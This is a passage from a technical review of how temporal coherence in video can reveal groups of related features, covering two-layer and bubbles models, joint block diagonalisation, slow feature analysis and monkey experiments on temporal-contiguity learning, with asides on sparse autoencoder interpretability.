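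Estimating the model means finding *M* and the filters together. With the filters held fixed, *M* is, up to a constant factor, the best linear predictor of the current magnitudes from the previous ones:

*M* = *K*₁*K*₀⁻¹

where *K*₀ holds the covariances between magnitudes in one frame, and *K*₁ those between magnitudes now and one delay earlier. With *M* held fixed, the algorithm changes the filters so as to raise

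sum over *i* and *j* of *M*(*i*, *j*) cov(|*y*ᵢ(*t*)|, |*y*ⱼ(*t* − Δ*t*)|)

while keeping the outputs uncorrelated and at unit variance. The algorithm repeats these two steps. Hurri and Hyvärinen derived the objective for the filters heuristically, because a rigorous derivation was too difficult, and checked by simulation that the procedure recovers a model of this kind. There is also an intuitive reading. Immediately after a new estimate of *M*, the sum equals the total variance in the current magnitudes that the previous magnitudes explain, so the algorithm looks for filters whose strengths predict one another.

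To display the groups, they subtracted the smallest entry of *M* from all the others, set the diagonal to 1, and used multidimensional scaling, which places items on a map so that similar ones lie close together. On natural video, filters for similar orientations at nearby positions ended up as neighbours. The viewer has to decide where one group on the map ends and the next begins. The map also leaves out the difference between *M*(*i*, *j*) and *M*(*j*, *i*), which would show whether activity usually passes in one direction.

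The model assigns signs at random, so it cannot describe how a point moves around a circle. Its random inputs are also independent, so the magnitudes in one frame are independent of each other given the previous frame. The model therefore cannot represent two components that always switch on together without earlier activity.

### Activity bubbles

The bubbles model represents such coincidences with a hidden event that several components share. Hyvärinen, Hurri and Jaakko Väyrynen set it out in 2003, following a shorter account by Hyvärinen. An image patch is again a sum of features, and each component is again a strength times a carrier:

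*x*(*t*) = sum over *i* of *a*ᵢ *y*ᵢ(*t*)

*y*ᵢ(*t*) = σᵢ(*t*) *z*ᵢ(*t*)

The components sit at fixed positions on a grid. At each grid position *j* there is a hidden signal *u*ⱼ(*t*), non-negative and independent across positions and frames. It is usually close to zero, with occasional large values. These signals determine the strengths:

σᵢ(*t*) = *F*( sum over *j* and τ of *h*(*i*, *j*) φ(τ) *u*ⱼ(*t* − τ) )

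The function *h*(*i*, *j*) is close to 1 for positions near each other on the grid and close to 0 for distant ones. φ is a smoothing window over time, such as a Gaussian, and *F* converts the smoothed sum into a strength. A large *u*ⱼ therefore raises the strength of all components near position *j* for several frames. Hyvärinen interprets such a bubble of activity as a short moving contour of one orientation and spatial frequency within a small region. The carriers remain independent, so individual components fluctuate freely inside the bubble.

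Fitting the model requires the probability of a video under given filters, which means averaging over all the possible hidden signals. That average has no simple formula, but an approximation does. Suppose that *F*(*r*) = 1/√*r*, so that the smoothed sum *r* is the inverse of a component's variance, and events correspond to small values of *u* instead of large ones. With Gaussian carriers, the log-probability of *y*ᵢ(*t*) is then

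−½ *r*ᵢ(*t*) *y*ᵢ²(*t*) + ½ log *r*ᵢ(*t*) + constant

Because *r* is a weighted sum of the hidden signals, we can rearrange the first term so that each hidden signal *u*ⱼ(*t*) multiplies a single pooled energy:

*e*ⱼ(*t*) = sum over *i* and τ of *h*(*i*, *j*) φ(τ) *y*ᵢ²(*t* − τ)

(This assumes that φ is symmetric.) The logarithm still ties the hidden signals together. Replacing the sum inside it by the one contribution from position *i* at time *t* can only make it smaller, because no contribution is negative, so the result is a lower bound. After that replacement, the average splits into a separate integral for each position and frame, which gives

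log-likelihood ≈ sum over *t* and *j* of *G*(*e*ⱼ(*t*)) + *T* log |det *W*|

where *T* is the number of frames. *G* is a decreasing, convex function, for example −√*e* up to constants. The last term is constant if the data have been whitened and the filters are orthogonal, so in that case fitting the model means choosing filters that maximise the sum of *G* over the pooled energies. Because *G* is convex and the average energy is fixed, the sum is largest when the pooled energy is usually near zero and occasionally very high.

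Narrowing *h*, φ or both gives the simpler models as special cases:

| Spread over neighbours, *h* | Spread over time, φ | Pooled energy | Property in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | *y*ⱼ²(*t*) | Sparseness, as in independent component analysis |
| None | Several frames | One component's recent energy | Temporal coherence |
| Nearby components | None | Energy of a neighbourhood in one frame | Topography |
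| Nearby components | Several frames | Energy of a neighbourhood over several frames | All three, as bubbles |

A rough expansion of *G* shows how the three properties combine. With the average energy fixed, the first term that depends on the filters is the variance of *e*ⱼ, which is a weighted sum of covariances between energies. The variance of a component's energy measures sparseness. The covariance between its present and past energy measures temporal coherence, and is the quantity in Hurri and Hyvärinen's first objective. Covariances between neighbours' energies in the same frame measure topography. A bubble adds the covariance between one component's energy and a neighbour's energy a few frames earlier, and grouping over time depends on this lagged term. The expansion is not numerically accurate, because energies of sparse signals have extreme values, but it identifies which statistics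 matter.

If *h* is 1 within fixed blocks of components and 0 between them, the neighbourhoods become separate subspaces of a chosen size. In every version, we choose *h* and φ in advance, whereas the two-layer model learns *M* from the data. The method then assigns filters to positions so that neighbours are active together. Because *h* is fixed, a bubbles model with blocks of two will return pairs whether or not the data contain any. To judge whether the pairs are real, we need to compare the energy correlations within blocks with those between blocks.

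### Joint block diagonalisation

A different approach keeps to linear correlations but uses many of them at once. Suppose that the input is a mixture *x*(*t*) = *As*(*t*) and that the signals in *s* fall into groups, with dependence within groups and none between them. Let *C*_τ be the matrix of covariances between the input now and the input τ frames earlier. Then for every lag

*C*_τ = *A* *S*_τ *A*ᵀ

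where each *S*_τ has zeros outside square blocks along its diagonal, one block per group. The blocks sit in the same places at every lag. Joint block diagonalisation searches for a single matrix *A* that produces this pattern in all the covariance matrices together. Theis (2005), in *Blind signal separation into groups of dependent signals using joint block diagonalization*, introduced algorithms that separate groups of dependent signals this way, building the matrices from several kinds of signal structure.

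A single block containing everything always satisfies the equation, so Cai and Li (2020), in *Identification of Matrix Joint Block Diagonalization*, look for the solution with the most blocks. Theis, in *Towards a general independent subspace analysis*, calls a group irreducible if no lower-dimensional part of it is independent of the rest. He proves that, apart from any Gaussian part, a random vector with finite covariance divides into irreducible independent groups in only one way, up to the order of the groups and a change of axes within each. In the Gaussian part, any rotation of uncorrelated signals also gives independent signals.

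That theorem concerns complete probability distributions, and lagged covariances contain much less information. Gutch, Maehara and Theis (2010) write in *Second Order Subspace Analysis and Simple Decompositions* that nobody had previously known whether covariances could separate groups at all. They define a type of group called a simple component and show that the decomposition into these components is unique. Cai and Li give two conditions that are jointly necessary and sufficient for a unique solution. The first is that no change of axes splits a block further at every lag. The second is that no two blocks behave so similarly across lags that their directions can be mixed without disturbing the block pattern.

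The drifting pattern from the start shows the method working. Filters A and B have a lag-one covariance block of

0.69 × [1, 1; −1, 1]

with rows for the current frame and columns for the next. Rotating the axes in the plane leaves this block exactly as it is, so no choice of axes removes the off-diagonal entries, and A and B form an irreducible group of two. But this depends on the pattern always drifting the same way. If half the patterns drift left and half right, the off-diagonal entries average to zero and the block becomes 0.69 × [1, 0; 0, 1] (a diagonal matrix with equal entries). The method would then report two separate one-dimensional groups with arbitrary axes, and Cai and Li's second condition fails. Averaging each lagged matrix with its transpose, as slow feature analysis does, has the same effect.

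Two symmetric matrices, one of them a covariance matrix of full rank, can always be diagonalized together, so slow feature analysis with one lag never produces a block larger than one. Finding larger blocks requires at least three symmetric matrices or some asymmetric ones. *On the blind source separation of human electroencephalogram by approximate joint diagonalization* (2008) adds that two-matrix methods are very sensitive to errors in estimating the matrices, and describes using several lags.

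With real data, noise fills in the zeros, and an exact block diagonalisation would put everything into one block. Theis therefore ignores entries below a threshold, and notes that choosing the threshold is not trivial. In one simulation he generated 100 matrices of size 40 × 40, with ten blocks of size one to six, and added noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 decibels. With a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm found the correct block sizes. The entries inside his blocks were random numbers between −1 and 1, so each block had plenty of internal structure, whereas a plane whose two coordinates are uncorrelated at every lag has no such structure.

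That algorithm first makes the matrices as diagonal as possible, as if every signal were one-dimensional, and then reorders the columns to collect the remaining off-diagonal entries into blocks. Theis proves that a block solution that is as diagonal as possible within each block is a local minimum of the diagonalisation cost, but there may be other minima that are not block solutions. Lahat (2012), in *Second-Order Multidimensional Independent Component Analysis*, proves that fitting one-dimensional signals and clustering them afterwards gives a larger expected error than fitting the groups directly. This is relevant to clustering SAE decoder directions, though her proof covers linear mixtures, not sparse autoencoders. Joint block diagonalisation also assumes that *A* has no more columns than the input has dimensions, which isn't true of a dictionary of 16,000 latents for a residual stream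 of 2,304 dimensions.

Covariances from different stretches of the recording can replace covariances at different lags. Lahat uses a model in which the covariance is constant within each stretch and changes between them, and *Invariant Subspace Decomposition* (2024) block-diagonalises a series of covariance matrices that change over time to separate invariant from residual subspaces. Such matrices do contain information about strength. If two components share a strength and are otherwise independent, their covariance block in every stretch is the average energy of that stretch times the identity matrix. Block-diagonalisation therefore again gives two one-dimensional blocks, but with identical energies over time. Finding the group requires comparing the energies of separate components over time, as the magnitude models do directly.

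### A circle and a gated pair

A constructed example compares a genuine two-dimensional feature with two unrelated ones. The time steps may be video frames or token positions. A feature is present with probability 0.1, and its presence has a correlation of 0.8 with its presence one step earlier, so each appearance lasts for about five and a half steps on average. While it is present, its two coordinates are

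*y*₁ = √2 cos θ and *y*₂ = √2 sin θ

with a fresh random angle θ at every step. The point always lies on a circle with squared radius 2. When the feature is absent, both coordinates are zero.

In the comparison case, the same presence signal gates two independent Gaussian features with unit variance and separate meanings. The value of one gives no information about the other except whether the gate is open. In both cases, each component's energy averages 1 while the gate is open and 0.1 overall, and the two components have zero linear correlation at every lag.

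The covariance between energies at different steps depends only on presence, since the angles and Gaussian values are drawn afresh at each step. Presence has variance 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so its covariance is 0.072 at lag 1 and 0.0576 at lag 2. In both cases, the energies of the two components have these same covariances at those lags, but the variance of a single energy differs. For the circle, the mean square of 2 cos² θ is 1.5, so the variance is 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.01 = 0.14. For a Gaussian feature, the mean square of the energy when present is 3, so the variance is 0.1 × 3 − 0.01 = 0.29.

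At lag 0 the values within one step also matter. On the circle, the average product of the two energies during presence is 0.5, because one is low when the other is high, and their covariance is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. For the gated pair the average product is 1, and the covariance is 0.09. Dividing by the variances gives the correlations:

| Lag between the two energies | Circle | Gated pair |
|---|---|---|
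| 0 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

The two cases are almost identical at lag 0, and both have clear correlations at later lags, so a search for component pairs whose energies predict each other would find both. Lagged energy correlation therefore shows that two components tend to be present together, but it cannot by itself show that they jointly encode one feature. The circle's correlation is larger at lag 1 because its variance is smaller. The covariances are equal, so the link over time is no stronger.

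In the two-layer model, the least-squares estimate of *M* has four equal entries for both the circle (0.40 each) and the gated pair (0.30 each), so both look like tight groups. The entries also shrink as the group grows. With ten Gaussian features behind one gate, each entry would fall to 0.075, because the regression divides the same prediction among ten inputs. A fixed threshold on *M* could therefore miss a large group while finding a small one.

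The gated pair fits the bubbles model's definition of a group exactly, because its two components share one strength and have independent carriers. With energies summed over two steps, putting both components in the same block raises the variance of the pooled energy by 45% compared with putting them in separate blocks with unrelated partners. For the circle, the increase is 53%. Joint block diagonalisation of lagged covariances finds neither the pair nor the circle, because all those covariances are zero.

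Comparing lags does add some information, because the rise from 0.29 to 0.51 on the circle means that the energies constrain one another within a step. To measure this constraint, we can use the later lags to estimate the covariance that shared presence alone would produce at lag 0. The covariance is multiplied by 0.8 at each step, going from 0.072 at lag 1 to 0.0576 at lag 2, so the estimate for lag 0 is 0.09. The gated pair has exactly this covariance, so shared presence explains all of it. The circle's covariance is only 0.04, a shortfall of 0.05. Dividing by the probability of presence gives a covariance of −0.5 between the two energies while the feature is present. Each energy has a variance of 0.5 during presence, so their correlation there is −1, as it must be when they have a constant sum.

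How visible this is depends on how strength is measured. With absolute values instead of squares, as in the two-layer model, the circle's correlation rises only from 0.60 to 0.64 between lags 0 and 1, while the gated pair's falls from 0.61 to 0.49.

The rise also depends on how the angle moves. If the angle stays fixed during each appearance, the lag-one energy correlation on the circle is 0.22, below its lag-zero value and close to the 0.25 of the gated pair. If the angle advances by an eighth of a cycle per step, the correlation is 0.51, the same as for fresh angles, and if it advances by a quarter of a cycle, the correlation is 0.81. A two-dimensional feature whose content stays the same while it is present would fail this test, although the backward extension might still detect it if the angle changed over longer lags.

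The opposite error can occur when two one-dimensional features take turns. Suppose that while the same gate is open, exactly one of two features is active at each step, chosen at random, with a value of √2 or −√2. Their energy correlation is −0.05 at lag 0 and 0.38 at lag 1, a larger rise than the circle's. This pair is reducible by the definition of Engels and colleagues because the two features never occur together. Rotating the axes by 45° distinguishes the pair from the circle. The rotation moves the four possible points to the corners of a square, where both energies equal 1 whenever the gate is open, so their correlation at lag 0 becomes 1. The circle's correlation at lag 0 remains 0.29 under any rotation.

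## Learning from natural video: do the predicted groups appear?

Natural video, unlike a constructed example, has no labels showing which components belong together, so researchers who fitted these models to it judged the groups mostly by how closely they resembled cells in the visual cortex.

The criteria can only work if strong filter responses last longer than one frame. Körding, Kayser and colleagues (2004), in *How Are Complex Cell Properties Adapted to the Statistics of Natural Stimuli?*, used video from a camera on the head of a cat roaming a forest in Zürich. They write that the video's frames are 40 ms apart, well within the time over which orientations in natural scenes stay strongly correlated. Kayser, Einhäuser and colleagues (2001), in *Extracting Slow Subspaces from Natural Videos Leads to Complex Cells*, write that the correlation between patches fades gradually as the frames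 get further apart.

### Filters and pooling learned together

Hurri and Hyvärinen took 200,000 samples of 16 × 16 pixel patches from natural image sequences, with a lag of 40 ms. They subtracted the local mean, normalised the patches and kept 160 principal components, which hold 95% of the signal energy. They also removed linear correlations over time. This affects what the result means because, on nearly static video, their objective would favour sparse filters whether or not anything persisted through change. If two frames were identical, the product of squared responses in the objective would be *y*⁴, whose average at fixed variance measures sparseness.

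Maximising the persistence of each filter's response strength gave filters that were oriented and confined to part of the patch, like simple cells, and that together covered several scales. They also resembled the filters that sparse coding learns from images. This result concerns single filters, not groups.

Hurri and Hyvärinen fitted their two-layer model to the same data. Unlike earlier two-layer models, theirs did not need one layer fixed by hand. The resulting map placed similar filters near each other and also had a larger-scale order, with horizontal features on the left and vertical ones on the right. But the researchers judged the grouping by eye, from a map with tight clusters magnified for display. They describe neighbours by orientation and position, not by phase, so it is unclear whether the map brings together the quarter-cycle pairs that a moving edge should produce. Filters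 for similar edges also respond together within a single frame, and the researchers did not compare the map with one from shuffled frames, so we cannot tell from the map alone how much of the grouping came from the lag.

### Slow groups of a fixed size

Kayser and colleagues built the grouping into the model by assigning four filters to each of five units. Each unit's output was the square root of the sum of its filters' squared outputs, and training made that output as slow as possible at fixed variance. The data were 11,000 pairs of 10 × 10 patches, each pair from the same place in two consecutive frames, reduced to 30 principal components and whitened. The four filters of a unit had to be orthogonal but were otherwise unconstrained.

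After training, the four filters of each unit shared an orientation and differed in position, so the unit responded to a bar of that orientation at any position. It also responded equally to bright and dark bars, but this follows from the squaring and was not learned.

When Kayser and colleagues paired frames at random, the filters lost this organisation. That was almost guaranteed, because the difference between two unrelated values has twice the variance of either, so with random pairs every choice of filters has the same expected score. The control shows that the network doesn't produce such groups by construction, but not whether single frames contain enough information to find them.

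In their other, more informative control, they trained the network on frames increasingly far apart, up to a gap of 24 frames, or nearly a second. As the gap grew, the units became less selective for orientation and more selective for position, and the two measures of selectivity became indistinguishable in the limit of uncorrelated frames.

Körding and colleagues scaled the approach up to 100 units with two filters each. They used two minutes of video, 30 × 30 patches that faded out toward the edges, and principal components 2 to 100. The objective rewarded slow units and penalised correlations between units, but did not require a unit's two filters to be related. Most pairs still learned the same orientation and spatial frequency, with a phase difference close to a quarter cycle, like A and B in the moving-edge example. The units had similar properties when eight half-squaring filters replaced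 the two squared ones, when 10% of the patches were shuffled, and when simulated eye movements held half of the patches still.

### Quadratic slow feature analysis on artificial motion

Neither model can represent inhibition, because each unit only adds up squares. Berkes and Wiskott (2005), in *Slow feature analysis yields a rich repertoire of complex cell properties*, allowed every polynomial of degree two. They made sequences totalling 250,000 frames by sliding, rotating and zooming a 16 × 16 window over 36 photographs. Each input held two consecutive frames, or 512 numbers, which they reduced to 100 principal components. This gives 5,150 functions, of which they analysed the slowest 100.

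Of these 100 units, 98 responded best to an edge-like pattern and tolerated shifts of its phase. The researchers used the physiologists' index of relative modulation, which divides the oscillation of a response to a drifting grating by its mean. Cells below 1 count as complex, and no unit exceeded 0.16. Many units also had properties that the classic energy model lacks:

- Nine had a second, smaller response peak at right angles to the preferred orientation.
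- Ten responded at least 20% less when the pattern became too long, and seven when it became too wide.
- Some responded to motion in one direction only.

The spread of orientation tuning matched recordings from cortex, but the spread of frequency tuning did not. The model's frequency tuning values were concentrated between 0.3 and 1.4 octaves, while the values for real cells are spread fairly evenly.

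The inhibition makes it harder to identify groups from a slow function. Each output is a weighted sum of squared filter responses, and some of the weights are negative, so an edge at one orientation may raise the output while an edge at another lowers it. The eigenvectors with large weights of either sign span a subspace that can contain two features with opposite effects. The directions with positive weights are therefore better candidates for a group. The 100 functions also don't divide the input into separate subspaces. If each of the 98 edge-like units needs at least two directions, separate subspaces would require at least 196, but the input has only 100, so the subspaces must overlap.

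Berkes and Wiskott also mixed the 100 units by an arbitrary rotation, which preserves the space of slow functions they span but discards their order from slowest to fastest. The mixed units still tolerated phase shifts, but some responded to several orientations and frequencies, unlike complex cells.

Two further controls tested how the groups depend on the motion in the sequences and the content of the images. Sequences with translation gave phase-tolerant edge detectors, with or without rotation and zoom. Rotation alone gave circular patterns and zoom alone gave small central spots, neither of which exists in primary visual cortex. When the researchers replaced the photographs with random noise that had the same power spectrum as natural images but no objects or contours, the results were almost identical.

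The noise result follows from how motion mixes the outputs of a pair of filters. Suppose a Gaussian noise image moves an eighth of a cycle per frame, left or right with equal probability, past wide filters A and B whose stripes are a quarter cycle apart. Within a frame, the outputs of A and B are independent Gaussian values, so their energies are uncorrelated. A method that ignores frame order cannot pair the filters, because every set of orthogonal filters fits whitened Gaussian data equally well. Between frames, the motion shifts part of A's output to B, so A's energy has a correlation of 0.5 with B's energy one frame later, although the linear correlation averages to zero over the two directions.

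A moving image can therefore reveal a pair of directions that no still image contains. In the noise, the two directions belong together because the movement of the window keeps exchanging them, not because they represent a feature that is sometimes present and sometimes absent. Groups found by slowness may similarly reflect the transformations in the data and depend little on what is being transformed.

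The amount of motion also matters. According to Berkes and Wiskott, Hashimoto (2003) trained quadratic units by gradient descent on a version of the same objective, but only a few became complex-like and most of the rest were unstructured. Berkes and Wiskott suggest that the 8 × 8 patches may have been so small relative to the motion that consecutive frames had almost nothing in common, or that gradient descent may have stopped at a poor solution.

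### A presence variable with varying attributes

The models so far define a group by the behaviour of its total energy. Berkes, Turner and Sahani (2009), in *A Structured Model of Video Reproduces Primary Visual Cortical Organisation*, instead give each group an explicit on-off variable. Their model describes an image patch as

*x*(*t*) = sum over *i* of *s*ᵢ(*t*) × (sum over *j* of *z*ᵢⱼ(*t*) *w*ᵢⱼ) + noise

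Here *s*ᵢ(*t*), which the researchers call the feature's identity, is 1 if feature *i* is present in frame *t* and 0 if not. The attributes *z*ᵢⱼ(*t*) are continuous numbers that determine how the feature looks in that frame, and the vectors *w*ᵢⱼ span the subspace of its possible appearances. Each identity variable switches on and off with a probability that depends only on its previous state. Each attribute is a Gaussian signal of unit variance that drifts at its own rate. Features appear independently of one another, and the attributes within a feature vary independently.

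The model can also learn how many vectors each feature needs. Berkes and colleagues started with 30 features of six attributes each, or 180 vectors. Each vector had a prior centred on zero, with a learned width. An extra vector makes the model more flexible, which lowers the probability of any particular fit, so a vector that explains too little shrinks to zero and drops out of the model. The fitting method, variational Bayes, estimates a distribution over the hidden variables and parameters rather than a single best value for each.

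The video came from a camera on a cat's head. Windows of 20 × 20 pixels, with the mean removed, were reduced to 81 principal components of equal variance. Each of the 500 training rounds used 60 new sequences of 50 frames. At the end, 96 of the 180 vectors remained, and most features kept two to four vectors each.

The vectors within each feature resembled edge filters with similar position, orientation and frequency but different phases. In response to a drifting grating that matched one of these features, the estimated probability that the feature was present rose quickly to nearly 1 and stayed there, while its attributes oscillated with the moving stripes. All the presence variables counted as complex cells, with a relative modulation of at most 0.28, and all the surviving attributes as simple cells, with at least 1.45. In the standard model, simple cells feed complex cells, whose output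 discards the phase. This model instead estimates both together, using presence variables for whether an edge is there and attributes for its appearance.

Berkes and colleagues compared the groups with pairs of simple cells recorded from the same electrode in cat cortex. In both the model and the cortex, paired filters had closely matched orientations, slightly less well matched frequencies and unrelated phases. For group size, one study of anaesthetised cats had found that most complex cells depend on two directions and a few on one, three or four. Studies with other animals or stimuli had found a wider range, up to eight. The model's group sizes fall within this range but tend to be larger than those in the cat study.

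The model comes close to a definition of a multidimensional feature. It represents intensity and content separately and gives the content several coordinates. The data also determine the size of the group, up to the limit of six.

Yet the model describes a group in the same way as the gated pair from the previous section, except that the group's attributes drift slowly. Two unrelated signals that always appeared together would fit under one presence variable, which would take fewer variables than giving each signal its own. We recognise the learned groups as single features because we can look at the filters and see one edge in several positions. That evidence comes from outside the model, and we can't view directions in a language model's residual stream as images in the same way.

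The attributes also evolve independently, so the model cannot represent how motion turns one phase into the next. Berkes and colleagues suggest a possible extension in which the attributes influence each other over time. Any preference for particular axes within a group comes partly from the prior. The researchers gave the attributes slightly different expected speeds because otherwise every rotation of a feature's subspace would be equally good.

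### Grouping from still images

Berkes and colleagues tested the role of time by shuffling the frames and fitting the model again. Groups still appeared, because directions that are active together within single frames can still share a presence variable. More vectors remained (122 instead of 96), some features disappeared, and most of the rest kept all six attributes, the maximum allowed. Filters within a group still had similar orientations, but their frequencies matched much less closely. Presence variables (at most 0.63) still counted as complex cells and attribute variables (at least 1.34) as simple cells, though the two were less separated.

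Shuffling the frames also worsened the fit. On 50 new batches of 3,000 frames, the lower bound on the log-probability was 1.7% to 4.5% better for the model trained on ordered frames. Some of this advantage may be trivial if the test frames were in their natural order, since only that model had learned that features persist. The change in group size is better evidence, because training on ordered frames separated groups of two to four features from larger sets that merely occurred together.

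Other researchers have learned groups without any video. Independent subspace analysis divides the filters into groups of a fixed size and makes the total activity of each group as independent as possible of the others. In *Publications by topic*, an annotated list of his papers, Hyvärinen describes how complex-cell properties emerged when he and Patrik Hoyer applied this method to images in 2000. In a later paper, he and Urs Köster found that the subspace model describes natural images better, by a statistical criterion, than a model with ungrouped components. This result supports grouping in still images without relying on a comparison with cortex.

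Without its spread over time, the bubbles model reduces to a kind of topographic independent component analysis. According to the same list, that method already produces an ordered map and complex-cell properties from image data. An ordered map from a bubbles fit is therefore weak evidence that temporal coherence produced the groups. The relevant comparison would be a bubbles fit with the time window removed or the frames shuffled.

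Körding and colleagues ran independent subspace analysis on their own cat video, with 24 units of four filters, and compared the result with their slow units and with published recordings from cortex:

| Property | Cortex | Slow units | Sparse, independent units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of orientation tuning | 56° | 38° | 37° |
| Index of frequency tuning | 46.9 | 51.9 | 40.5 |
| Modulation by a drifting grating | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
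| Aspect ratio of the receptive field | 1.02 | 1.09 | 1.73 |

Both objectives produce narrower orientation tuning than real cells have. The slow units are much closer to cortex in modulation and shape, and the result was similar when the researchers applied a sparseness objective to their own two-filter units. They conclude that only slowness adequately explains complex cells.

The modulation figures for model and cortex do not measure quite the same thing, because a unit that adds squared outputs responds twice per cycle of the grating, while a real complex cell does so only to a limited degree. Low modulation is also close to what the slowness objective optimizes. A response that rises and falls as stripes pass changes quickly, so training on moving images removes that variation directly. A sparseness objective has no term that does this. The aspect ratio is better evidence because the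 slowness objective has no term for the shape of the receptive field.

*Slowness and sparseness have diverging effects on complex cell learning* compares independent subspace analysis with a version that differs only in maximising slowness. It tests both on natural movies and on translated, rotated and scaled images, and finds that the two objectives produce substantially different receptive fields. This contradicts the earlier view that slowness and sparseness would produce the same complex cells, a possibility Kayser and colleagues raised after noticing that their filters resembled those learned from photographs. Adding time can therefore change which directions are grouped together, even when both methods produce groups that look like complex cells.

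### Scale and the standard of success

All these fits are small:

| Fit | Source of motion | Patch, in pixels | Input dimensions | Groups sought | Directions per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurri and Hyvärinen, two-layer | Natural image sequences | 16 × 16 | 160 | Not set | Read from a map |
| Kayser and colleagues | Cat camera | 10 × 10 | 30 | 5 | 4, fixed |
| Körding and colleagues | Cat camera | 30 × 30 | 99 | 100 | 2, fixed |
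| Berkes and Wiskott | Window moved over photographs | 16 × 16, two frames | 100 | 100 slowest functions | Not fixed |
| Berkes and colleagues | Cat camera | 20 × 20 | 81 | Up to 30 | Up to 6, learned |

Patches of this size can hold an edge but not an object. Several of the groups also had a preset size. Only the presence-and-attribute model estimates group size, and most of its shuffled groups reached the upper limit, so their natural size is unknown.

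Preprocessing seems to matter less. Kayser and colleagues found no significant change in selectivity when they varied the number of principal components, and Berkes and Wiskott obtained phase-tolerant edge detectors from 10 × 10 patches without reducing the dimensionality. Berkes and colleagues argue that equalising the variances is harmless because it is a linear step that learning can undo. But these checks concern pixels, where the discarded low-variance directions are mostly fine detail. Such directions could matter more in other kinds of representation.

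Resemblance to cortex is a limited test of whether the groups are real. The cells of primary visual cortex are well studied, so a match is informative about the brain, but the cortex may group its inputs by criteria other than the statistics of the video. A match also does not single out one model, because independent subspace analysis, slow subspaces, quadratic slow feature analysis and the presence-and-attribute model all produce units that physiologists would classify as complex cells, even where their filters differ. A more direct test would compare energy correlations within and between groups on new video, using pairs of filters that are equally similar in both cases.

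Berkes and colleagues propose tests on the brain. If complex cells signal presence and simple cells describe appearance, stimulating a complex cell should activate the simple cells in its group. In the standard model, where signals flow only from simple to complex cells, the stimulation should have no effect on the simple cells. They also suggest showing two sequences that end in the same frame, chosen to be one that a particular simple cell prefers. The cell should respond more strongly to that frame when the earlier frames suited other simple cells in its group than when they lay outside the group's subspace.

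## Animal experiments that alter temporal continuity

Simulations can show that grouping features by time would produce units like those in the brain, but not that the brain groups this way, because independent subspace analysis obtains similar units from still images. Experimenters can test this more directly by changing which images an animal sees in succession. If neurons learn to pool inputs that are active close together in time, pairing images that don't normally follow one another should make them pool inputs they otherwise wouldn't, and an animal raised without temporal continuity should develop less pooling.

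Most of these experiments measure a neuron's tolerance, which is how well it keeps its preference for one object over another when the objects change position, size or some other aspect of their appearance. Monkeys have many tolerant neurons in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the brain pathway that recognises objects. When an object changes position or size, it activates different cells at earlier stages, so a tolerant neuron must combine inputs from many of those cells, much as a complex cell combines filters of different phase.

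### Objects that change during an eye movement

Each jump of the eyes, or saccade, moves an object's image across the retina, while the object itself normally stays the same. Li and DiCarlo (2008), in *Unsupervised Natural Experience Rapidly Alters Invariant Object Representation in Visual Cortex*, broke this regularity. They used pairs of objects, P and N, chosen so that the recorded neuron responded more strongly to P. A monkey looked freely at a blank screen until one of the objects appeared above or below the centre of its gaze, then made a saccade to it. At one of the two positions, the swap position, a computer replaced the object with the other one during the saccade, so that a P seen off-centre became an N at the centre, or the reverse. At the other position, which served as a control, the object stayed the same.

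If neurons group images that appear close together in time, the swaps should link N at the swap position with P at the centre, and the neuron's preference for P at the swap position should shrink. This preference shrank within hours, while the control position showed little average change. The difference between the responses to P and N fell by about 5 spikes per second for every 400 swaps.

An earlier experiment suggests that people learn in a similar way. In *Temporal Contiguity Training Influences Behavioral and Neural Measures of Viewpoint Tolerance*, volunteers made saccades to objects. In half of the trials, the object changed into another during the eye movement, without their knowledge. Afterwards, they confused the two objects more often across positions.

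### Size changes without eye movements

The brain might have a special mechanism for linking images across saccades, so the result might not apply to temporal grouping in general. Li and DiCarlo (2010), in *Unsupervised Natural Visual Experience Rapidly Reshapes Size-Invariant Object Representation*, therefore repeated the experiment with size in place of position. They recorded from two monkeys, at one IT site per day, for two to three hours. For each site they chose P and N from 96 objects and measured the responses to both at three sizes, 1.5°, 4.5° and 9° of the visual field.

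During the exposure periods, an object changed size 100 ms after the monkey looked directly at it. If the large size (9°) was that day's swap size, a medium P became a large N and a medium N became a large P, while changes between medium and small preserved identity. Each change occurred equally often in both directions, and the swap size alternated between large and small from one site to the next.

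Over 27 sites, the preference for P fell by 9.2 spikes per second for every 800 swaps at the swap size, with no significant change at the control size. The design excludes several other explanations:

- Adaptation to repeated images would have affected both sizes, because the monkeys saw both equally often.
- Brightness cannot explain the effect, which was the same whether the swap size was large or small.
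- A general drift in the recordings would also have changed the responses to a second pair of objects, which the monkeys saw only during tests. Those responses did not change on average.
- Small involuntary eye movements occurred during fixation, but Li and DiCarlo found that they could not account for the result.

The response to P fell while the response to N rose, and the average firing rate stayed the same, so the neurons had not simply become less responsive.

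Objects rarely change size and identity suddenly outside a laboratory, so in a second experiment, with 15 sites in one of the monkeys, P turned smoothly into N over 200 ms while its size changed. The preference fell by 10.3 spikes per second at the swap size and rose by 2.8 at the control size. Across both experiments, 17 of 42 sites individually showed a significant decrease at the swap size, compared with three at the control size, about as many as expected by chance.

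Breaking an existing tolerance is weaker evidence than building a new one. An average site began with a preference for P of about 20 spikes per second and lost roughly half of it in a session, too little to reverse the preference. Li and DiCarlo therefore looked at sites that began with a weak preference at the swap size or position, and these came to prefer N. At sites that began with a weak preference at the control size or position, the normal pairings strengthened the preference for P. Picking sites by their low starting values could have produced an apparent rise by chance, but Li and DiCarlo used separate data to pick the sites and to measure the change. These analyses included the earlier position data, though the subgroups were small.

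Blinks, lights going off and objects passing in front of one another also create false pairings in everyday vision. *Unsupervised Learning of Invariant Representations in Hierarchical Architectures* (2013) discusses why such errors do not ruin tolerance. One likely reason is that they are inconsistent. A cup may disappear behind a book today and behind a person tomorrow, whereas the monkeys saw the same wrong pairing hundreds of times in an afternoon.

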